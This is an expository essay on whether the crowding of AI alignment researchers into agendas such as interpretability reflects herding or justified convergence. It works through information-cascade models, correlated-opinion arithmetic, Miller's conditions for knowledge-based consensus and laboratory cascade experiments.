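# How to Tell Herding from Justified Convergence Among AI Alignment Researchers

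## The dispute over crowded alignment agendas

AI alignment research tries to ensure that highly capable AI systems behave in ways people can accept, even under untested conditions. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) treats alignment as a core part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures and government standards. Alignment researchers divide into research agendas, which are lines of work with shared methods and a shared account of how they would make AI safer. A few agendas attract a large share of the researchers. These researchers may have copied one another, or each may have weighed the evidence and reached the same conclusion, and counting them doesn't show which happened.

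Much of the argument concerns interpretability, the study of what a neural network has learned and how that produces its behaviour. Its mechanistic branch traces behaviour to particular internal parts and the computations they carry out. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counts work on interpreting highly capable systems as part of AI safety research, which grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Even practitioners have not settled whether interpretability makes models safer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, think it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list misallocated resources among the approach's risks.

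### Rival explanations for the same crowd

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, bluntly suggests that mechanistic interpretability is popular because of who supports it. Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, which nobody will explain by tracing its smallest parts, and that more than a decade of attempts has produced almost nothing. They conclude that attention should follow that record, not "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". A month earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay urging more work on interpretability.

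Hendrycks and Hiscott do not identify any researcher who changed course because of a grant or an Anthropic essay. Their charge rests on the mismatch they see between poor results and steady enthusiasm. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve leaders, which is that AI attracts mathematically inclined people who like the idea of a complete, nuts-and-bolts understanding. Even Amodei's influence is hard to classify. His essay gave reasons for the work, for example that opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient. A student persuaded by these reasons was responding to an argument, but another might have joined because Anthropic's chief executive believed in the work, and a third because Anthropic was hiring.

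*The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 post-mortem of the field, argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. It attributes this mainly to selection, which it illustrates with two invented newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying. If this happens across a field, most of the researchers who remain will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

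The essay does not name interpretability, and it concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. It assumes the streetlight claim without trying to prove it. The mechanism still deserves attention because selection can fill an agenda even when researchers don't look at each other's work.

A third explanation for interpretability's popularity is that it offers well-scoped projects, real traction and quick feedback, while most of the other alignment research directions that might help are miserable to work on. A commenter proposed this in reply to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an online essay that compares interpretability with the American moon programme, which shared much of its technology with ballistic missiles. The essay argues that companies have a motive to steer idealistic researchers towards interpretability because tools for seeing inside a neural network might help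 them build stronger models. The commenter thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major difference to AI capabilities, and that its appeal to researchers was a simpler explanation. Other commenters added that the skills carry over to well-paid engineering jobs.

Enthusiastic leaders, easy progress or quick feedback could each fill the interpretability sessions at a conference, and attendance alone can't show which of them did. Easy progress and quick feedback are nearly the same observation. *The Field of AI Alignment* treats ease as a distraction from the problems that count, whereas the reply treats traction as something any researcher would naturally weigh, although its writer also often argues that the field studies what is easy to study rather than what matters. Some researchers may also have joined the crowd by adopting a new label without changing their experiments.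 Barez and colleagues describe how separate groups in language and vision research came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

Transformer's December 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the field's social setting. Much of the field's money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers share offices, friends and partners in a handful of cities, and many publish first on LessWrong, a community forum, rather than at academic conferences. The article raises the concern that people in this setting may mistake groupthink for truth and that research may gather in a few small clusters. It gives interpretability as an example and cites Hendrycks's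 charge as support.

The article shows that researchers in the field are in close contact. Contact spreads fashions, but it also spreads results, warnings and job offers, so a close-knit field would converge faster under any of the explanations above. A more telling detail is that academic language researchers complain that interpretability trainees keep reinventing existing methods, which suggests that newcomers read one another more than they read the older literature.

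### Four causes of clustering

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1990s, often among investors, and much of their vocabulary applies here. In *Rational herding in financial economics*, Devenow and Welch (1996) mention "what research to work on" as a decision in which people herd, and they found the word difficult to define. In its loosest sense, herding is any behaviour that correlates across people, which includes investors buying the same stock because the same news reached each of them separately. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call it a herd whenever everyone acts alike from some point on, even if people can see all of each other's evidence and settle on the right answer.

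In the alignment dispute, "herding" needs a narrower meaning that depends on why researchers choose an agenda. Researchers herd when they choose an agenda because others chose it, though their own evidence would have led them to a different one or to none. Convergence is justified when many researchers choose the same agenda because the evidence each has assessed supports it.

Justified convergence happens when researchers respond independently to evidence. Each researcher starts with a private signal, which is the evidence or judgement they have before learning what others chose. It might be a failed experiment, a close reading of a paper, or a hunch from years of training models. If most private signals favour interpretability, most researchers will choose it even if nobody copies. A common shock is an event, such as a new model or a striking paper, that moves many researchers at once without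 any of them copying. Observers can easily mistake this for herding because both produce a sudden rush into one agenda.

People also copy for information. A researcher with a weak private signal sees where capable colleagues are working and infers that they know something. The crude form is social proof, or treating an option's popularity as a sign of its merit. Bikhchandani and colleagues recall an experiment in which the experimenter's confederates stared up at nothing and drew a crowd that stared with them. Deference is more selective, because people adopt the judgement of someone they believe knows more. An information cascade begins when earlier choices outweigh the private signals of one newcomer after another. People then rationally ignore their own signals and follow earlier choosers, so later choices add no evidence to what the first few supplied.

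Someone who thinks the crowd is wrong can still have reason to copy it to protect their reputation. In the models that Devenow and Welch review, employers judge managers against their peers. A bad investment looks like incompetence if the manager made it alone and like bad luck if everyone made it, so even able managers have reason to follow the crowd. A doctoral student could be in the same position. A failed project in an area that no hiring committee recognises may raise doubts about the student's judgement that a failed interpretability project would not.

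The remaining cause is a shared payoff or constraint. Grants, jobs, mentors, computing power and quick feedback push many researchers in the same direction, whatever they think of each other's judgement. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why mechanistic interpretability appeals to academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some of these payoffs grow as more researchers make the same choice, for example because they share tools. Economists call this payoff complementarity. Barez and colleagues released a set of worked code notebooks with their survey, and each such release makes interpretability a little easier for the next person to enter.

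Shared payoffs fit neither definition. Bob works on debate because it is work he can do, not because he copied anyone or concluded from the evidence that debate is the best route to safe AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge is harder to classify, because researchers might trust Anthropic's leaders, want to look sound to them, or need the grantmakers' money. Most real cases involve several of these factors at once, as Bikhchandani and colleagues say of their own subject.

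### What a researcher would have done otherwise

Behind the definitions is a counterfactual question: would this researcher have chosen the agenda without seeing others' choices?

A useful test for herding is whether a researcher would still choose interpretability if she had the same tools, jobs, mentors and published results but didn't know what other researchers had chosen. She is herding if she would have gone elsewhere or had no preference, but not if she would still pick interpretability, however much she gains from other people's software. It is less useful to imagine that nobody else had ever worked on interpretability, because that also removes the tools, mentors and jobs. Hardly anyone would then take it up, and by that standard nearly everyone in any established field is a follower.

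Nobody can rerun a researcher's career to see what they would have worked on under different influences. Researchers who want to tell herding from justified convergence therefore need an identification strategy, a study design that lets data separate one cause from others that would produce the same pattern. Alternatively, they can ask people for an independent impression, which is what a person would believe from their own reasoning before adjusting for others' opinions. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* in effect urges readers to form one well away from circles that commercial pressure may have shaped, because people naturally copy those who look successful. But someone who has spent three years among interpretability researchers may no longer know what their independent impression was, or may never have had one.

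None of this settles whether the agenda is good, meaning that it would reduce the danger from AI by enough to justify the number of researchers it occupies. Researchers can herd onto a good agenda or justifiably converge on a bad one.

| | Good agenda | Bad agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent choice** | Researchers each examine the methods, find real promise and converge | Researchers each examine the same misleading early result and converge on a dead end |
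| **Copied choice** | Newcomers follow a well-informed pioneer without checking and end up in the right place | Newcomers follow early enthusiasts and keep their own doubts to themselves |

As the table shows, researchers can choose a bad agenda without copying one another, though critics of interpretability tend to infer copying from the agenda's faults. Saliency maps, one of the techniques that Hendrycks and Hiscott list as failures, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. The maps looked convincing, but a 2020 paper showed that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Someone who adopted saliency maps before then could have studied them carefully and alone, and still been wrong. Defenders make the opposite mistake if they treat a future success, such as catching a dangerous model, as proof that the people who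 built the field chose it on their own evidence.

### Why some deference is reasonable

People learn from others because others often know things they do not. Suppose that one of two agendas, A and B, is better, with nothing to favour either at the outset. A newcomer's own judgement on such questions is right 60 percent of the time, and it points to B. A senior researcher whose judgement is right 80 percent of the time has chosen A. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that A is better is

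(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

The newcomer should go with A. This is herding by the definition above, because her own evidence led her to B. Herding can therefore be an individual's best choice.

The newcomer would have chosen A whatever her own judgement had been, so a later observer who sees two researchers on A has learned the view of only one. The effective number of opinions, meaning how many independent judgements a set of correlated judgements is worth, is therefore one. Deference is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but a newcomer who defers to a senior alignment researcher may well be relying on results that no other team has checked.

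Few researchers are wholly followers or wholly independent, so herding is a matter of degree. One way to express it is as the change in a researcher's probability of choosing an agenda once she knows what her colleagues chose. Suppose a researcher who knew only the methods, results and jobs would choose interpretability with probability 0.5, and that this rises to 0.7 once she also knows which agendas her colleagues chose. Their choices then account for 20 percentage points. The difference could be close to zero for a specialist with ten years of experiments, and very large for a student who arrived last month with no view.

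## What theory says herding should look like

When a newcomer defers to a better-informed colleague, the next arrival has one independent opinion to learn from instead of two. Two papers modeled what happens when a long line of people reason this way. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described the information cascade, and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reached a similar result with a different model. Banerjee's examples include academics who take up a topic because it is "hot".

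In both models, everyone is trying to pick the better option, and nobody wants to fit in. They see what earlier people chose but not why, and they reason correctly from that.

### How two early joiners can settle everything

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to join an agenda. The agenda is equally likely to be good or poor, and joining is worthwhile only if it is good. Each researcher has a private signal that is favourable with probability 0.7 if the agenda is good and 0.3 if it is poor. The signals are independent given the agenda's quality. Each researcher sees all the earlier choices, and anyone who finds the odds exactly even tosses a coin.

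The first researcher has only her own signal, and she follows it. If she joins, the second researcher can tell that her signal was favourable. He joins too if his own signal is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses the coin. Two joiners therefore mean either two favourable signals, or one favourable signal and a coin toss. The chance of seeing them is

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if the agenda is good, and

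(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if it is poor.

A third researcher who sees two joiners puts the odds that the agenda is good at 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. An unfavourable signal of her own would divide those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but that still leaves a probability of 57 percent, so she joins whatever her signal is. The fourth researcher knows this and learns nothing from her choice. He has the same evidence she had, so he joins too, and so does everyone after him.

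If the first two researchers both stay away, they start the opposite cascade, in which nobody ever joins. If one joins and the other stays away, their signals must have differed, so the third researcher starts again from even odds.

| First two researchers | Probability if the agenda is good | Probability if the agenda is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 0.595 | 0.195 |
| Both stay away | 0.195 | 0.595 |
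| One joins, one stays away | 0.210 | 0.210 |

A split only restarts the process, so the chance that the sequence ends in the wrong cascade is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. The chance that a cascade has begun is 79 percent by the time the third researcher chooses and 99.96 percent after ten researchers.

If eleven researchers each judged the agenda alone and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 8 percent of the time. Three would be wrong only 22 percent of the time. A thousand researchers who choose in sequence can therefore do worse than three who don't see each other's choices. The error rate for choosing in sequence depends on how people break ties. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues use in their 2021 survey, anyone who is torn follows their own signal, and wrong cascades occur 15.5 percent of the time, which is still about twice the error rate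 of the eleven.

Banerjee gives a more extreme case with restaurants. Everyone starts out believing that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she falls back on the slight initial preference and goes to A. All the others follow. If she had followed her own signal and gone to B, the third diner would have learned her signal and gone to B as well, along with the rest of the line. Banerjee calls this harm to later diners a herd externality. The second diner's choice was reasonable given what she knew, and she had no incentive to inform the people behind her.

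Cascades can also drive people away from an option. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reviewing. He can't judge its quality perfectly, so the news reasonably makes him more inclined to reject it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections has even more reason to do so. Researchers could keep avoiding an alignment agenda for the same reason after two respected people tried it and dropped it, so the fact that nobody works on it would be little evidence about its merits.

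### Marks that a cascade should leave

One sign of herding in the model is that a cascade's direction depends heavily on who chose first. Suppose two researchers have favourable signals, two have unfavourable ones, and anyone who is torn follows their own signal. Everyone joins if the two with favourable signals choose first, and no one joins if they choose last, even though the four signals are the same.

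A small difference in early researchers' skill can also change how often the whole field is right. Suppose the first researcher is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent. The second researcher defers to her, as does everyone after him, so the whole field is right 71 percent of the time. If her accuracy were 69 percent, the second researcher would trust his own signal over hers. Later researchers would have more than one opinion to learn from, and the field would be right about 80 percent of the time. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, had judges vote from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges' opinions informative.

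Detecting this dependence on early choices requires several groups that faced the same question with roughly the same evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) give the example of tonsillectomy, an operation that surgeons performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. Such a comparison is hard to make in alignment because the field is young and most of its members know each other, so their views did not develop in separate groups.

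How quickly people converge is a poor guide to whether they are herding. The survey describes a model in which people can wait before choosing and don't know how well informed the others are. Everyone waits until the best-informed person chooses, and then the others immediately follow. This would look like a response to a common shock, even though everyone would be relying on one person's information.

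A cascade's later choices should also carry almost no information. In the worked example, an onlooker who sees two people join should be 75 percent confident in the agenda, and no more confident after seeing 200 join. Followers still receive private signals in the usual proportions, but their choices don't reveal them. If the agenda is poor, the cascade should therefore include many people with private doubts, since seven in ten followers have unfavourable signals and join anyway. Only those seven are herding in the sense used here, because the other three would have joined on their own evidence.

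Complete agreement is another possible sign of herding. If twenty researchers each relied only on their own evidence, and that evidence pointed to the right answer 70 percent of the time, they would all reach the same conclusion less than one time in a thousand. When they do all agree, something probably links them. They may have copied each other, but twenty people who shared all their evidence would also agree.

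### Fragility as a test

The most useful sign of herding is how easily contrary evidence upsets the consensus. In a cascade, a little can be enough, because public confidence stops rising after the first few choices.

Suppose two researchers have joined an agenda, a cascade has begun, and 200 more have followed. A team then publishes a result that is five times as likely if the agenda is poor as if it is good. This divides the odds that the agenda is good, about 3 to 1, by five, so public confidence drops from 75 percent to about 38 percent. The next researcher's choice now depends on her own signal. If it is favourable, she is 59 percent confident in the agenda and joins; otherwise she stays away. If she stays away, the researcher after her will do the same even with a favourable signal, and a cascade out of the agenda has begun. The old cascade would restart only if two researchers in a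 row joined.

Even a result only slightly more than 1.3 times as likely under a poor agenda as under a good one would make the next researcher consult her own signal. Such a result is weaker evidence than a single private signal, which has a ratio of 2.3. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in a 1992 paper that public evidence weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade, no matter how many people have joined it.

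Suppose instead that twenty researchers had shared their private signals openly, fourteen favourable and six unfavourable. Each unfavourable signal cancels a favourable one, which leaves eight favourable signals. The odds that the agenda is good are then (7/3)⁸, or about 880 to 1. The same bad result cuts them to about 176 to 1, and confidence stays above 99 percent. A newcomer with an unfavourable signal would stay away only after four independent results of that strength.

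One moderately bad result should stop newcomers from joining a cascade but hardly affect a group that has pooled a lot of evidence. It should also hardly affect a group that conforms because of penalties or benefits, since that kind of conformity usually gets stronger as more people join. Shared interpretability software, for example, stays just as useful after a disappointing result about safety.

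To apply the test, an observer has to know how strong the bad news was, since strong enough evidence should break up any crowd. The 1992 paper offers hybrid corn in a New Mexico village as a possible reversed cascade. The new seed tripled yields, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. Two years later it was down to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. But taste matters a lot in a food crop, so a village that had weighed everything carefully at the start might have dropped the corn just as fast once people had eaten it.

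The observer should also look at newcomers, because everyone in the model chooses only once. The model doesn't apply to people who have already spent three years on an agenda and have students, code and a reputation that depend on it. They may stay after bad news for reasons unrelated to how the crowd formed. This matters for any real test, including one that uses the retreat from sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method.

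Fragile crowds can change direction more often than the facts do. In an example from the 1992 paper, 100 people choose in turn, and then there is a 5 percent chance that the better option changes. Even though each person's signal is right 90 percent of the time, the crowd has a more than 9 percent chance of reversing. A new AI model could change which alignment agendas are worth pursuing, but it could also make researchers wrongly suspect such a change, and some agendas would then gain or lose popularity even though their merits hadn't changed.

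Because cascades are fragile, a little public evidence can correct a wrong one. With private signals that are right 75 percent of the time and no public evidence, the crowd has settled on the correct cascade by the thousandth person in 81 percent of cases. An average of one public signal per thousand people, no stronger than anyone's private one, raises this to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent. A steady supply of independent results that bear on an agenda's value would therefore correct most wrong cascades. Alignment researchers publish plenty of papers, but these test whether a method does what it was designed to do much more often than whether it would make a dangerous system safer.

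### When strong evidence breaks the herd

In the worked example, nobody has a private signal better than 70 percent. Smith and Sørensen built a more general model in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000). In a 1996 draft of the paper, they wrote that wrong herds can arise if and only if there is some limit to how strong private signals can be.

Suppose that a researcher occasionally runs an experiment that leaves her, on that evidence alone, 95 percent sure that the agenda is poor. She stays away even though two others have joined, and the next researcher realises that only strong evidence could have made her do so. If signals of any strength can turn up, however rarely, every wrong herd will eventually break. If signal strength is limited, strong signals still give some protection against wrong herds. Eyster and Rabin (2010) calculate that if private evidence against a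 poor agenda can sometimes justify 95 percent confidence, people who reason correctly will herd onto it no more than about 5 percent of the time.

Alignment researchers probably seldom get evidence this strong about an agenda as a whole, so the worked example's 70 percent may be too high. An experiment can show convincingly that a particular interpretability tool fails, but one person's experiments can show much less about whether interpretability would help with a system more capable than any yet built.

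The theorem also has limits. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data could distinguish a world in which very strong signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur. Even when people are certain to reach the truth eventually, it can take so long that an observer couldn't tell the delay from a permanent mistake. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, a later paper, connects economists' emphasis on signal strength to models with only two possible states of the world, such as a good agenda and a poor one, and argues that people's preferences can matter as well as their information. Alignment researchers are choosing among a dozen agendas that might each be somewhat useful, so the two-state result may not apply directly to them.

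Differences in people's aims can also make their choices hard to interpret. Smith and Sørensen find that when preferences differ, people may keep splitting between two options forever without anyone learning from past choices which is better. They call this confounded learning. One researcher may join interpretability to reduce danger and another because neural networks are fascinating. If outsiders can't tell their motives apart, each choice is weaker evidence about safety. A lasting split between two agendas therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers judged them independently.

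Uniform behaviour does not prove that there is a cascade either. When signals can be arbitrarily strong, everyone eventually settles on the right option, but each person would still switch if their private evidence were strong enough. The 2021 survey calls this a herd without a cascade. Its members still use their own judgement, but their private evidence never turns out to be strong enough to change their choice.

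### When researchers talk, hedge or compete

Alignment researchers see much more than each other's choices. They publish papers, argue online and explain why they left a project. If they shared all their private signals, evidence would accumulate and the crowd would eventually be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore looked, in their 1992 paper, for examples in which people act in sequence, learn more from actions than from talk, and face no penalties or payoffs that enforce uniformity. Alignment research meets these conditions only loosely.

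However, researchers learn only part of what their colleagues know. Someone who works on a method for four months and gives up may never write it down, and nobody can read every paper that does get written. The 1992 paper notes that few physicists can examine the evidence on all the major theories, so most must accept their colleagues' overall decisions. It therefore predicts that a theory's success will depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters. A newcomer to alignment, choosing among agendas in a few weeks, has even less time to examine the evidence.

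Choices would reveal more if people could make them in finer steps. Banerjee observes that a person who can vary the size of an investment shows others how confident she is. Similarly, a researcher who spends one day a week on interpretability shows her colleagues a different level of confidence in it than one who spends five. Many important choices don't allow this, though, since a doctoral student usually writes one thesis and a new employee joins one team.

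Academic credit also works against herding, because it rewards whoever is first. Banerjee adds a prize for being the first person to choose the right option and finds that people resist following others for longer. If the prize is only modestly larger than what followers get, people still follow after very few others have chosen. Even with a large prize, uninformed people follow, and once enough of them have chosen the same option, informed people follow too. Keeping early choosers from seeing one another's choices works better in the model, because everyone who chooses later can then learn from several independent judgements.

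### Naive imitators

The reasoning so far assumes that people recognise when earlier choices were themselves imitation. Eyster and Rabin study people who make the natural mistake of treating each earlier choice as though it reflected only the chooser's private signal, forgetting that the chooser was also influenced by the choices before theirs. If 100 people go to a restaurant one after another, a fully rational observer may infer only two favourable signals, while a naive observer infers 100.

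In their main model, each person's choice reveals exactly how confident they are, and private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Rational people in this setting always learn the truth eventually, but naive people may not. The second person's choice already reflects the first person's signal, so a naive third person who learns from both choices counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first few signals are misleading, they can outweigh all the later ones.

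Eyster and Rabin simulated this and found that naive groups became completely confident in the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time. By the tenth person, about 11 percent of naive choosers gave the truth a probability of 5 percent or less, compared with 0.2 percent of rational ones. Rational people can herd on the wrong option, but they can rarely be very sure of it. If two possibilities start out equally likely, a rational person will be 99 percent confident in the wrong one at most about 1 percent of the time.

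This makes the fragility test less reliable, because a crowd that stays confident after bad news may have good evidence or may have counted the same evidence many times. In the worked example, a naive newcomer who sees nine joiners counts nine favourable signals and puts the odds in the agenda's favour at about 2,000 to 1, where a rational newcomer would put them at 3 to 1. After a public result that is five times as likely under a poor agenda as under a good one, she is still more than 99 percent confident. She joins, just as she would if the field had openly pooled twenty signals and fourteen were favourable.

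A crowd's collapse after weak bad news is therefore stronger evidence of a cascade than its survival is of justified convergence. Later work supports the worry about overconfidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe shoppers who assume that every buyer of a popular product has a separate reason to like it, and so overrate its quality. Bohren shows that people who misjudge how much others' information overlaps can hold on to wrong beliefs even when there is enough evidence to correct them.

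In a naive crowd, confidence should drift upwards as more people join, even when nobody has published anything new. Rational confidence doesn't drift predictably, because someone who expects to be surer next month should already be surer today. An observer could therefore check whether researchers grow more confident in an agenda as more people join it, during periods when the evidence barely changes. Eyster and Rabin present their naive chooser as a deliberate extreme, and laboratory experiments can test how closely real people resemble her.

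### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that fifty researchers agree that an agenda is promising. The weight of their agreement depends on how far their errors overlap. Let each of *n* researchers estimate the agenda's value, and let each estimate be the true value plus an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

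σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

Setting this equal to the variance for *m* independent estimates, σ²/*m*, and solving for *m* gives the effective number of opinions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With fifty researchers and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or about 4.6.

| Correlation between errors | 10 researchers | 50 researchers | 500 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
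| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, the limit is five, so 450 more researchers of the same kind add less than half an independent opinion. Adding a few people whose errors are less correlated with everyone else's would help much more.

A correlation of 0.2 can arise even if people copy only within their own teams. Suppose fifty people work in five teams of ten, every member adopts the team leader's view, and the leaders judge independently. The average correlation between two people's errors is then about 0.18, and the fifty opinions are worth exactly five independent ones. Shared training or a shared data source could produce the same correlation without any copying.

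The formula is best used for rough estimates, because it assumes that all researchers are equally accurate and gives their estimates equal weight. More seriously, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and nobody can calculate those errors without knowing the agenda's true value. Correlation between opinions is easy to measure but is a poor substitute, because competent people who study a clear question will agree simply by being right.

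A low effective number also doesn't show that anyone herded. Suppose a paper reports a result that is four times as likely if an agenda is good as if it isn't. Fifty researchers, none of whom knows what the others think, start from even odds, read the paper, find it sound and conclude with 80 percent confidence that the agenda is good. Each of them is justified, and so is their convergence. But an outsider who has also read the paper should not become much more than 80 percent confident on hearing that all fifty agree, because they all rely on the same result, and a bug in the experiment would mislead all fifty.

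Readers' agreement with a paper adds evidence for it if they might have caught a mistake. If a flaw in the paper's reasoning is visible on the page and each careful reader has a 30 percent chance of spotting it, the chance that ten readers all miss it is about 3 percent. The silence of fifty readers is therefore good evidence against a flaw of that sort, but almost no evidence against a bug in code that none of them has run. A second team that repeated the experiment from scratch would add more evidence than another fifty readers.

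Richardson, Davis and Keil, in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, describe an earlier experiment in which people were more sceptical of three agreeing informants when all three had looked at the same ball from an urn than when each had drawn their own. Richardson and colleagues also warn against treating independence as an end in itself. Influence can make a group more reliable, for example when people defer to those who know more, but deferring to those who know less makes the consensus less reliable.

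### Miller's conditions for a consensus based on knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller addresses the same problem without the arithmetic in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013). Scientists can agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias or a common enemy. Miller argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions for this. Social calibration means the people who agree share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so they are agreeing about the same thing. Apparent consilience means the evidence seems to come from several different methods that support the same conclusion. Social diversity means the people who agree have varied backgrounds and interests.

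These conditions give the right result for the fifty readers of one paper. Each reader is justified, but the consensus fails the consilience condition because the evidence comes from a single experiment. This is no criticism of the readers, since Miller's test concerns what an outsider may infer from agreement, not whether individual researchers had good reasons. A field could meet either standard without meeting the other.

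A cascade is harder to rule out. In the worked example, the first two joiners determine what everyone after them chooses, and the 200 people who follow could come from universities, companies and governments in thirty countries. Their diversity would make a shared political or commercial bias a less likely explanation, but it wouldn't make copying less likely, because people from any background can see who joined first. Diversity is evidence against copying only when some of the people formed their views without seeing what the others chose.

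Checking for consilience would detect many cascades, since a field that had only followed its first two members would have little varied evidence. Miller's word "apparent" matters, though, because researchers who have crowded into an agenda will produce papers using many techniques, and those papers may all rely on one untested assumption. In interpretability, for example, several methods might assume that a network stores each concept in a form that researchers can isolate. Agreement among those methods would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent methods.

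Calibration conflicts with the other two conditions. Researchers who share standards and assumptions can understand and check each other's work, but they are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which raises ρ. Interpretability may have too little calibration, because its practitioners don't all agree on what would count as understanding a network, but also too much, because many of them trained with the same tutorials and mentors.

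A consensus can also rest on knowledge without meeting Miller's conditions. If one mathematician proves a theorem and a computer checks the proof, a small and uniform group of specialists can know the theorem is true from a single line of evidence. The conditions are therefore better suited to empirical questions that no single result can settle, such as the value of an alignment agenda.

These conditions apply to beliefs, but an agenda's headcount measures how many people work on it. A researcher who thinks interpretability has a one in five chance of mattering might still choose it because she is good at it or because every alternative looks worse to her. Fifty such researchers could work on interpretability without agreeing that it will succeed. To apply the conditions to alignment, an observer would first need a claim that researchers accept or reject, such as "interpretability will reduce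 the danger from advanced AI more than the same effort spent elsewhere".

Miller's conditions also leave out the order in which people formed their views, which the cascade model depends on. Two groups could look equally calibrated and diverse and cite the same range of evidence. But if the members of one group wrote down their judgements before hearing anyone else's, while the members of the other spoke in turn, the first group's agreement would deserve much more weight.

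## Laboratory experiments on following others

In a laboratory, economists can give each participant a private signal before she hears from anyone else. Because they know both the signal and the right answer, they can see when she drops her own evidence to follow the crowd.

### Urns and coloured balls

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. In the standard version, two-thirds of the balls in urn A are one colour and two-thirds in urn B are another. Participants take turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they think it came from. Everyone hears the announcements but sees only their own ball. A correct guess earns money.

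If people go with their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced, two opening announcements of urn A put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of A. A third person who draws B's colour should then still announce A. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most rounds where early announcements favoured one urn. In theory, one in five cascades in this version settles on the wrong urn.

So people do sometimes set aside what they have seen, and for good reason. But the third person might also have announced A because she was simply following the majority or disliked disagreeing with the others. With two mirror-image urns and a short line of people, these motives lead to the same answer as careful reasoning.

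### Cutoffs in place of choices

For most followers, it is also impossible to tell from the announcement whether they used their own draw. A participant who draws A's colour after several others have announced A would announce A whether she relied on her ball or ignored it.

Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, dealt with this by eliciting beliefs. They replaced the balls with signals that could take any value in a range, and asked each participant to commit to a rule before seeing her signal. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) used the same method in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*. There, eight people each receive a random number between −10 and 10. Action A pays if the eight numbers add up to zero or more, and action B pays otherwise. Each participant first names a cutoff. The computer then shows her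 number and plays A for her if it is above the cutoff and B if it is below.

The cutoff shows how much weight she gives to her own number. At 0 she relies on it entirely. At −10 she will play A whatever her number is, which puts her in a cascade. At −8 she leans heavily towards A, but a very low number would still change her action.

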